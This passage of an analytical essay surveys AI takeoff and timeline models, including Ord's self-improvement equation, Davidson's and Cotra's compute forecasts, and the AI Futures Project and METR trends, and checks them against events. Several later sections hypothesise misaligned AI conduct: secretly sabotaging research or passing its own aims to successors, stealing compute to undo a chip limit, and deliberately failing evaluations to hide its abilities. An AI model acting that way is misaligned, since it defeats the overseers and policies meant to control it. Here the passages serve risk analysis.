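They don't think opacity changes much, because breeders shaped animals for centuries without knowing about DNA. But breeders can see the traits they select for, such as whether a dog bites. Firms in Ely and Szentes's model also choose with a purpose, but they fail because they can't see small faults. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, similarly gives each belief a score on alignment tests and a separate real effect, so developers who select on the score may keep a harmful belief that tests well.

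Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to produce it, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without developers correcting the trend, and Boudry and Friederich see no compelling reason to expect that. The theorem about small faults gives a possible reason, but only if machines inherit their software from the machines that built them. If a developer kept a clean master copy and installed it on every new machine, the errors would not accumulate.

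That remedy would be less useful if AI systems designed their own successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case. Boudry and Friederich point out that such systems would probably plan their own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But the AI would then be doing the planning, and its plans might not suit people.

They also accept that AI systems which copied themselves without supervision could become dangerous. Boudry returns to this in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a reply to three scientists who distinguish AI that people breed from AI that evolves in the open. He thinks AI that evolves in the open is further off than they suggest. Chassang sees something like this evolution in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. There is no sign that the agents copied themselves, but they shared ideas on a message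 board, and later agents adopted an earlier one's mistaken belief about how their task was scored. Developers can control which models they release and still have little control over which ideas spread among those models.

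## Compute and takeoff models that turn the intelligence explosion into an equation

If AI systems design their successors, how quickly they improve matters as well as their goals. I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky treated whether it would as an open question about returns on investment. An AI that gets better at research can use its new ability to improve itself again, but the second improvement might be larger or smaller than the first. He wanted each side in the debate to write down the curve of returns it had in mind, so that others could check it against evidence such as the evolution of human brains or the progress of chess programs.

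He started from Fermi's pile, where k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round of fission. He matched three views about AI to three ranges of k. If k is below 1, each step forward takes exponentially more work, and millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than one would. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and people have some chance to react. If k is far above 1, a single system can improve itself too quickly for people to react.

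In the pile, k was 1.0006. The number of neutrons took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of them came late, from the breakdown of fission products. With the same k but no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return from each round. Most later models of AI concentrate on the return.

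### An equation for self-improvement

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces several recent models to an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995, long before his work on extinction risk. With S for the quality of AI software and L for the amount of research labour, it says

dS/dt = δL^λ S^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number usually less than doubles their output. The exponent β is above zero, because good ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling of S therefore takes longer than the last.

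Now suppose AI does all the research. If S measures how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, and C is the stock of chips, then L = CS. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

(dS/dt)/S = δC^λ S^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. Forecasters often write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the exponent on S.) If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes four months.

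| Length of each doubling | r | Time until software is 32 times better | Time until it is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times the last | 2.1 | 11 months | 13 months |
| Same as the last | 1 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 times the last | 0.8 | 30 months | 8.7 years |

In the first row, all the doublings together take 4/(1 − 0.7), or about 13 months, after which the equation gives infinitely good software. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Researchers expect growth to follow the equation for a while and then slow down, as a growing population does when it runs short of food.

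The bottom row shows that Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. Each AI in that row builds a better one, but no explosion follows. In his verbal argument, Good went straight from the possibility of improvement to its acceleration, and the equation shows what else has to be true for improvement to accelerate.

### Measuring r before it matters

AI does not yet do all the research, so forecasters estimate r from human research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference. If algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown, r is above 1. Progress should then accelerate once better algorithms also supply the research effort.

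In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collect estimates of this kind. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning Atari-style games from less data and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The estimate for image recognition alone ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. They put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4, after allowing for new abilities that efficiency measures miss.

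They then lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, because the number of chips was also growing during those years. Researchers use chips to run experiments, so some of the progress that looks like the result of cleverness may have come from bigger experiments. If the number of chips stopped growing, ideas might run out sooner. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r = 2, the equation reaches infinity in under three and a half months. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and software gets about 13 times better in the first year.

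More data of the same kind would help less than one might hope, because the numbers of researchers and chips grew together. That makes it hard to tell from the historical record what either would have achieved without the other. Weitzman's two damage formulas have a similar problem, since they match at every temperature anyone has measured.

Forethought also points out that a fizzle could still be fast. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in ten months before progress slows. This would happen when AI could already do all AI research, so even people confident that r is below 1 would have little time to prepare.

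AI could improve chips as well as software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a 50% chance that better software alone would keep progress accelerating, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. These feedback loops also strengthen each other. In a simple case, the amount of AI labour is software quality times chip quality, and AI works on both. If r is 0.6 for each, neither could sustain an explosion alone, but every doubling of research effort doubles their product 1.2 times, which is enough to sustain one.

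In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive the general condition for explosive growth with any number of research fields, where advances in one can speed up progress in others. Their model also includes the extra research that a richer economy can pay for. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Someone who asked only whether software could explode by itself might wrongly conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

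### How long each round takes

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers train a new model, test it and then use it to build the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that if the generation time can't fall below some minimum, software can't become infinitely good in a finite time, however much each generation improves on the last. This is because any finite period contains a finite number of generations, and each adds a finite amount.

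A reviewer of Davidson's earlier work had made a similar point in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, arguing that a curve can head for infinity only if delays in putting new technology to use approach zero. In reply to the version about training runs, Forethought says developers could make each run shorter than the last. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, for instance, a developer might use a threefold gain to finish sooner and the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model.

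Ord doubts that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, and he is probably right, but a minimum generation time would remove the infinity without removing much of the danger. In the first row of the table, suppose each doubling needs one round of training and no round can take less than a month. Software then becomes 1,000 times better in 16 months instead of 13. If each generation can also make a bigger jump than the last, a minimum reduces the danger even less. A system whose ability increases by the square of its current level once a month would go from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in four months.

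Ord makes the more basic objection that these models don't describe an intelligence explosion at all. S counts how many researchers the chips can run, so the equation describes what he calls a labour explosion. Yudkowsky had found the same gap in Hanson's model of emulated brains. Forethought deals with it by counting a new ability as a doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would. That works when enough ordinary researchers can replace one brilliant one. If no number of them can, the model still needs a value for the brilliant researcher.

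### From computing power to automated work

The equation starts from the point when AI can do all AI research. Another group of models estimates when AI will reach that point and what will happen before then.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human brain, and when someone could afford it. She measured progress in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In her framework, a system's ability depends only on this number. If a developer uses ten times as many operations and the algorithms are four times as efficient, effective compute rises 40-fold.

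Davidson added the feedback from partly automated work. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. According to *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, his best guess was that AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all of these tasks as to do 20% of them. He called this ratio the effective FLOP gap, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

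As AI takes over more tasks, it speeds up research on software and chips, and investors spend more once they notice its value. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* represents this with three production functions, for ordinary goods, hardware research and software research. Each function has a setting for how easily one kind of work can replace another, and this setting largely determines how much partial automation helps.

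Suppose AI does a fraction *a* of the tasks in a job at no cost, and the people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks. With the parameter value that a later model uses for coding, output rises by a factor of (1 − *a*)^(−1.5).

| Share of tasks automated | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | 1,000 times |

Automating half of the work brings very little of the benefit, because the work still has to wait for people to do the other half. Going from 90% to 99% automation helps much more. A steady rise in what AI can do might therefore look unimpressive for years and then transform research quite suddenly.

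Davidson assumed smooth progress and still got a takeoff of only about three years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous from one millimetre to the next but which nobody would want to ski down. In these models, whether progress is gradual is a separate question from how much time it leaves, so a forecaster can rule out sudden jumps and still expect the world to change faster than governments can respond. Before such models, people often argued about whether AI would arrive gradually or suddenly, as if a gradual arrival would leave plenty of time.

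Epoch AI, a research group, took the approach further with *GATE* (2025). Its full name includes the term "integrated assessment model", which is also used for climate models such as DICE. GATE links spending on chips and research to automation, and automation to economic growth. It makes rapid expansion expensive, which limits how quickly an economy can build data centres and factories. Users can change how well AI and people work together, how much research yields, how efficient hardware can get, and how much computation full automation needs.

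### Harder tasks that make others easier

One critic found that, oddly, raising the compute needed for full automation in Davidson's model can make early automation arrive sooner. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would need a training run of 10^36 operations, which put 20% automation at 10^32. If someone learns that the hardest tasks need 10^39 operations but sees no reason to change the estimate for 20%, AI in the model automates 6% of tasks about two and a half years earlier than before.

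The critic found the reason in the code. The user supplies the requirements for two levels of automation, and the model fills in the rest by stretching a single curve to fit them. Raising the top of the curve while holding the 20% point fixed therefore lowers the bottom. By the formula in the code, the computation needed to automate 5% of tasks falls by a factor of about 12. Since investors in the model recognize AI's potential at 6% automation, investment also comes earlier. The critic wrote another version of the curve in which the early tasks stay as hard as they were.

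This could be an easily fixed mistake, but the critic had a deeper objection. Davidson concluded that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a slower takeoff means full automation comes sooner. That follows in the model because a wider gap makes the early tasks easier, so AI starts helping with research earlier. But the result depends on changing one setting while holding all the others fixed, and in the real world, whatever slows takeoff might also change the others.

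If takeoff is slow because companies struggle to fit AI into complicated work, AI would probably be a poor substitute for people in research as well, and full automation could come later. The critic found plausible settings that give this result. So the lesson about the world depends on a premise Davidson hadn't argued for, that slow takeoff and late arrival have separate causes. He had also suggested that a takeoff of more than ten years is unlikely unless full automation is very hard. But a shortage of good data could delay automation of the later tasks and drive investors away, even if the computation needed was modest.

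The critic is right that these results need premises connecting the model to the world. Many prose arguments need such premises too, but few make it so easy to find where they are missing. In conversation, "a slower takeoff starts sooner" sounds like a law. Here the critic could open the code, find the line responsible and show what happened without it, and Davidson helped improve the critique.

### Research taste

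The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan used, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. The model divides progress into three stages but applies the same formulas in each.

In the first stage, AI learns to do all of a leading company's coding. The original version estimated the effective compute this would take from AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks AI can complete at a given success rate. But nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, so the revision also uses AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. A simple version of the speedup estimate assumes that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that AI could replace them all when they work 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to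 19 times their speed without AI, which takes about 21 months.

In the second stage, AI develops research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Coding matters less by then, because a company with unlimited programmers would still have limited chips for running experiments. The third stage begins when AI's taste matches that of the top human researcher and ends near the limits of intelligence.

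This partly answers Ord's complaint, since better taste lets a system get more from each experiment and doesn't just add copies. The explosion now also requires taste to improve fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

The first and last rows of the earlier table use ratios from this group's work. In the model behind its scenario *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the December 2025 model, each takes about 1.2 times as long when every input is set to its middle estimate and only taste improves. Doublings get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the old model. Most of the change seems to come from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The forecasters now base that estimate on how fast AI has moved from the level of a poor human performer to that of an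 excellent one at other skills.

People who had expected an explosion now think, on their middle estimates, that taste alone wouldn't cause one, and a reader can see which number to dispute. Verbal arguments rarely make the source of a change of mind this clear. A fast takeoff remains possible in the model because companies keep adding chips and coding still helps a little.

### A new kind of algorithm

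In all these models, AI capabilities rise smoothly with something researchers can count. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explicitly describes capabilities as increasing continuously with training computation and work on algorithms. Forethought's argument doesn't need sudden jumps either. That makes it more persuasive to people who doubt that jumps happen, but it also means that a new approach to AI has no variable of its own and can enter only as an unusually large gain in efficiency.

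The reviewer of Davidson's report thought this was a serious weakness. One example was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reviewer saw this as a change in kind, like the difference between a snap judgement and careful thinking, and "wouldn't be shocked" if a similar trick brought human-level AI within a few years. Measures of how efficiently an algorithm does tasks that were already possible can't capture this kind of advance.

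The reviewer also showed that the gain from a better design can grow with the amount of computation, rather than acting as a fixed multiplier. Researchers had compared two kinds of neural network, the older LSTM and the transformer, at different amounts of computation. Above a certain point the transformer did better, and its lead kept growing. By the reviewer's formula, using a transformer is equivalent to having about ten times as much computation in a training run of 10^24 operations, and about 1,400 times as much in a run of 10^36. A modeller who measured the advantage in the smaller run and assumed it stayed the same would underestimate it in the larger run by a factor of roughly 150. The reviewer calculated that three such changes before full automation could compound into an error of a factor of several million.

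A modeller could put such breakthroughs back. One of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model has wondered whether to treat a new paradigm as a yearly chance that the trend changes slope. This would be easy to add, but the yearly chance, like the hazard rate for extinction, would have to come largely from guesswork. The reviewer compared the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750, without knowing about electricity or aircraft, and still thought it worth doing because it gave people something definite to criticise.

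### Researchers with no aims

When forecasters write L = CS, they assume that every AI researcher works on its assigned task. None of the quantities in the following examples represents what the AI systems are trying to achieve. In Forethought's simplest example, identical AI systems write research papers that make the systems cheaper to run, and only the number of papers needed for the next doubling varies. Davidson and colleagues' condition compares the strength of feedback loops with diminishing returns. GATE's main settings cover costs, efficiency and how well people and machines work together.

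The forecasters know about the problem. Forethought recommends monitoring to stop a misaligned AI from "poisoning" later AI development. Ord warns that self-improvement could let one unaligned AI deliberately corrupt all its successors, then says that his paper is about the dynamics and not the risks. In the August 2026 revision of the AI Futures Model, one of its creators suspects that poor alignment could become the main obstacle to automating coding. He adds that the measured speed-up of programmers should already reflect this, since AI that misbehaves is less useful.

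That treats misalignment as lost productivity, which is the easiest part of it to put back into the model. If AI researchers secretly waste half their effort and λ = 1, every doubling takes twice as long, and the 13 months in the first row of the table become 27. The value of r is unchanged, so the explosion still happens, only later, which makes the sabotage look almost beneficial to anyone who wants more time.

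But a misaligned system might have no reason to slow down. It could do excellent work on making its successor more capable while quietly giving the successor its own aims. The equation would then predict the speed of progress correctly, and the forecasters would see nothing wrong. Their model would leave out who controlled the result, which was the main point of the verbal argument.

Goal drift is missing for a more technical reason. A continuous equation has no separate generations, so there is no step at which aims could fail to pass from one system to the next. Ord's version does have generations. As a made-up example, if each new generation had a 2% chance of losing the intended aims, the chance of losing them at least once would be 18% after ten generations and 64% after fifty. That chance depends on the number of generations, and hardly at all on whether they take one year or nine,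 but in one year people would have much less time to notice and step in. Nobody knows the real percentage, and it would surely vary, but a modeller could at least include it.

### Limits on computing power

Forecasters can also use these models to test policies before anyone adopts them. In the equation with λ = 1, halving the stock of chips has the same effect as halving the effort, so an explosion that would have taken 13 months takes 27. With a tenth of the chips, it takes 11 years. Limiting chips doesn't change r, so it delays the explosion without preventing it, and its value depends on what people do with the extra time. The August 2026 revision of the AI Futures Model simulates the leading company's training run partly so that its creators can estimate the effect of such limits in more detail.

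Some laws use a simpler version of the same idea. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. Unlike Cotra's model, neither threshold adjusts for better algorithms.

A fixed line therefore becomes more lenient as software improves. Forethought estimates that algorithms have been doubling in efficiency about every six months. At that rate, a model that would take 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in two years and no longer cross the European line. In an explosion like the one in the first row of the table, a model that initially needed 10^28 operations could fall below that line in just over a year. Forethought thinks such rules are a valuable start, but it also wants governments to monitor companies' research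 and test the systems they use internally. The EU's law allows some of this, because the European Commission can designate a model that falls below the line.

Counting the operations used to train a system has one advantage over testing its abilities, because a deceptive system can deliberately do badly on a test but can't change how much computation its developers have already used.

An AI with its own goals might respond to a cut in its computing power by finding more, for example by stealing poorly defended computing resources. Yudkowsky noted that uranium bricks, by contrast, don't try to push a control rod back out when someone pushes it into the pile. If a government halved a company's chips and the AI secretly replaced them from elsewhere, the delay from 13 months to 27 would disappear. This can't happen in the equation, because the modeller sets the value of C.

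## How the compute forecasts fared against events

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report centred its forecast for human-level AI on the 2050s. The debate has since moved to dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and by 2022 Cotra had revised her own estimate to 2040. Either her model left out something important, or one of its numbers was wrong. More data can correct a wrong number but can't supply a missing part of the model, so how far to trust later models depends partly on which error it was.

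### One growth rate

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander (2026) traces most of the error to the growth rate of effective compute. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It has grown about 10.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures that John Crox used in a 2025 report card on Davidson's model. Over five years, the difference compounds to a gap of roughly 230-fold.

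Both forecasters came close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, though they ignored the possibility of longer training runs. On algorithms they were far off, expecting gains of 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. To see how much each error mattered, suppose that human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020 and that growth is steady. (Cotra's own calculation was more complicated, so these years don't reproduce her date.)

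| Yearly growth in computation | Yearly growth from better algorithms | Years to a trillion-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2.77-fold, as expected | 1.3-fold, as expected | 22 |
| 3.6-fold, as happened | 1.3-fold, as expected | 18 |
| 2.77-fold, as expected | 3-fold, as happened | 13 |
| 3.6-fold, as happened | 3-fold, as happened | 12 |

Correcting the algorithms alone removes nine of the ten surplus years.

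Cotra's figure for algorithms came mainly from one study of image classification. It found that by 2019, programs needed 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That is a halving every 16 months, or gains of about 68% a year. Cotra then lowered her estimate, partly because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like this one, but can't yet do so with transformative AI, which doesn't exist. Later research found that measured progress differs about tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. Matching a 2012 program is an easy task, and researchers had already made the simplest improvements to it, while many improvements remained to be found at the frontier.

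Cotra acknowledged spending less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. She put more work into how much computation a human-level AI would need, and averaged several very different guesses. One, 10^45 operations, was an estimate for all the animal brains in evolutionary history. As Alexander points out, the extreme guesses cancelled each other out, and dropping them barely changes the result. The model used single values for key growth rates, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised as overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

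The weakness in the algorithm forecast was visible from the start. A blogger called Nostalgebraist mainly objected that the model depended on computer chips continuing to improve. He also mentioned briefly that its forecast for algorithms relied on one paper about image classifiers. He was wrong about which assumption would fail first, but he could find the one that did because Cotra had written it down.

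Davidson's model gave a date of 2043 for human-level AI with Davidson's own inputs, and 2030 when Crox put in Epoch's figures. This is good evidence for the wrong-number explanation, but weaker evidence that the model is right. The corrected date agrees with other people's forecasts, but nobody has reached human-level AI yet, so only the inputs have been checked against events.

### Did a new paradigm arrive?

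Yudkowsky had objected to the whole method in 2021. He distrusted the guesses about computation, and he expected someone to discover a new approach to AI that no multiplier for better algorithms could represent. He argued that if the existing approach would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find another one first.

Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, concluded in February 2026 that no such shift had occurred. He sees two changes in the trend of AI progress. The first, around 2010, was in how fast training runs grew, and Cotra already knew about it. The second came around 2024, when companies began letting models work for longer on each answer (test-time compute). He considers the second change too small to explain a twenty-year error.

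A user replying on the forum LessWrong argued that test-time compute was exactly the kind of thing Yudkowsky had meant. OpenAI had trained each earlier generation of GPT with roughly a hundred times the computation of the one before, but GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. If ability can rise by a generation without the usual increase in training, then a model that tracks training computation leaves out a source of progress. A commenter countered that long answers soon cost more than hiring people, so the technique had brought a couple of years' progress cheaply without changing the longer trend.

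They disagree partly about what counts as a paradigm, which nobody had defined beforehand. Whether the omission changed the forecast date is a more useful question. With Crox's inputs, Davidson's model gives 2030 without a separate term for test-time compute, so most of the twenty-year error can be explained without it, even if some recent progress can't.

The reply makes a better point about method. Rough estimates work when each part is off by a factor of two or so, because errors in different directions partly cancel, but averaging doesn't help when one part has no connection to reality. According to the reply, nematode worms contribute more than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary estimate. Even if baseless guesses at opposite extremes of a forecast happened to cancel, there would still be reason to doubt the middle.

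There is fair reason to distrust Cotra's guesses about computation, but they weren't what made her date wrong. Yudkowsky's argument that the date was too late has held up better. He argued that her model counted only one route to human-level AI, so any additional route could only bring the date forward. He was right that it was too late, but the existing approach turned out to be faster than she thought, and people didn't need the new one he expected. His argument was also hard to improve as data came in, because he offered no growth rate that anyone could correct.

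### Five years from a change of equations

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. One of the models behind the scenario extended a trend in time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives AI systems the same tasks.

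In one version, AI starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, a computational physicist who had read the code published a critique pointing out that all the doublings together take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite. The starting point hardly matters. If the target is ten working years of 2,000 hours each, close to one forecaster's choice, the curve reaches it in about 37 months from a start of 15 minutes and about 45 months from a start of 15 nanoseconds.

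The original simulations included no uncertainty about the 10%, even though it had an enormous effect. The physicist also showed that many other curves fit the past data equally well, and that running the model backwards produced an implausible history.

The forecasters blamed the backwards result largely on a bug and paid him $500. Fixing all the problems he and another critic had found, plus a few smaller ones, moved one forecaster's median for this version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. But the forecasters defended the accelerating curve. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, the doublings must speed up at some point. This argument supports acceleration in general but not the specific figure of 10%.

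Their new model, released in December 2025, made a larger difference to the forecast date for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of a company's best engineers much faster and more cheaply. With every input at its middle estimate, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The forecasters broke down the delay roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
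| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Counting the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

Part of the two years in the top row came from an assumption that the team hadn't noticed. The old model assumed that ideas never get harder to find, so an AI that permanently doubled the speed of research also permanently doubled the growth rate of software. The lead over software developed without that AI then grew without limit. In the equation that Ord traces to Jones, with r = 1 and a research workforce that otherwise grows steadily, permanently doubling research effort eventually makes software twice as good as it would have been, and the lead stops growing.

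Cotra's model included algorithmic progress but gave it the wrong value. The *AI 2027* model left out diminishing returns entirely, so changing its settings couldn't have corrected the error. The forecasters had to notice the omission. Most of the change in their views that year came from rebuilding the model rather than from new evidence about AI.

### Back to 2027

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had been growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo also reduced the time horizon he thought was needed for full automation from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

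The forecasters had also begun to compare events with their scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. By August, their estimates ranged from roughly 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. In that month's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. At 75% of the scenario's pace, full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027.

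In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain, though METR had no decisive evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's broader estimate as about twice the earlier rate of progress, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

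Five days after METR's report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. They all now expected an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

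A critic of the February grading pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI's contribution to research speed was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Nine months later, the forecasters estimated that this contribution was ahead of schedule. AI improved a great deal in between, but such a large swing probably also reflects how much people's estimates of it can differ.

### METR's trend and its limits

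METR's chart has changed less than the forecasts people make from it. The original dataset, published in March 2025, showed time horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 onwards. METR (2026) revised its tasks the following January and got the same long-run figure of 196 days. Recent progress was faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put it at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The post forecast a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

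Even a plain extrapolation was wrong. If time horizons had doubled every seven months, they would have grown about 3.3-fold a year, a third of the pace in that forum post.

The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and it moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, an error that size would shift a forecast by only about four months. It would be more serious if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, because that could distort the doubling time too. The available data can't rule this out.

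It is much less clear how well the chart represents ordinary work. Epoch AI also finds that progress has accelerated, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems designed evaluations for METR to use, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

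*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those in *AI 2027* are more than 110 times as long as either. If internal horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would amount to a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which would mean the forecasts have the wrong growth rate as well as the wrong starting point.

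The forecasters' latest model may have another omission. It treats the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field as further progress in AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that this step might depend on collecting data in other fields, which faster research at Anthropic wouldn't necessarily provide. METR's report covers only the automation of AI research, so a forecaster who shares this objection could accept everything METR found and still expect superintelligence much later.

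### What the simulations allowed for

In August, even the forecasters' most aggressive set of simulations gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred three months later. Cotra's model had given less than a 10% chance to today's median date. Both models included wide uncertainty, but only about the quantities their creators chose to vary and within the equations they used.

A reader can reserve some probability for a model's equations being wrong. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in a model that gave a 4% chance to what then happened, while some unknown alternative would have given it 30%. The reader's confidence in the model should then fall to about 55%. Someone who reserved nothing for alternatives would still trust the model completely and would only change its settings.

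One method in the November update kept the existing model and discarded every simulation that didn't match the new estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for an AI that could replace the research staff was February 2027. But if the model missed the new estimate because of something left out of the equations they all share, these simulations matched it by luck, and what they show after that point isn't much of a guide to the future. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and examined possible reasons for the model's failure without reaching firm conclusions.

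A correct date is weak support for the equations that produced it. The original *AI 2027* model, which contained a bug and left out diminishing returns, pointed to 2027, while the corrected model pointed to 2031. If coding is fully automated in 2027, the original model will have given the more accurate date, perhaps because its mistakes happened to offset something else that both models got wrong.

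Still, people who relied on judgement have done no better as a group. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and those who were slightly too optimistic were mostly company leaders. An expert's mistake can be hard to correct because nobody knows which part of their reasoning failed. With Cotra's model, Crox could replace the growth rates and calculate the effect. That is a large advantage, but it applies only to things already in the model.

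### Why deception and goals remain untested

These forecasts concern what AI can do and how soon. A safe system and one waiting for a chance to seize power would appear at the same point on METR's chart if they completed the same tasks, so even ten years of perfect forecasts would give no reason to revise the odds of having one rather than the other.

An AI that hid its abilities could distort the chart. Suppose one that could manage 28-hour tasks deliberately failed everything longer than seven hours. It would appear two doublings weaker than it was, and METR would place it about seven months behind the trend. Forecasters would see a slowdown and move their predicted dates later. When the AI stopped pretending, they would see a sudden jump, even if its abilities had grown smoothly.

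*AI 2027* raises the question of whether an AI has learned to be honest in general or only about things its developers can check. Its authors judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on track, but they couldn't grade this question the same way, because the scenario leaves it open and says researchers lack the tools to settle it. One commenter on the grading observed that people can score a benchmark prediction as soon as its date arrives but have to wait for something to go wrong before they can score a claim that a model is aligned.

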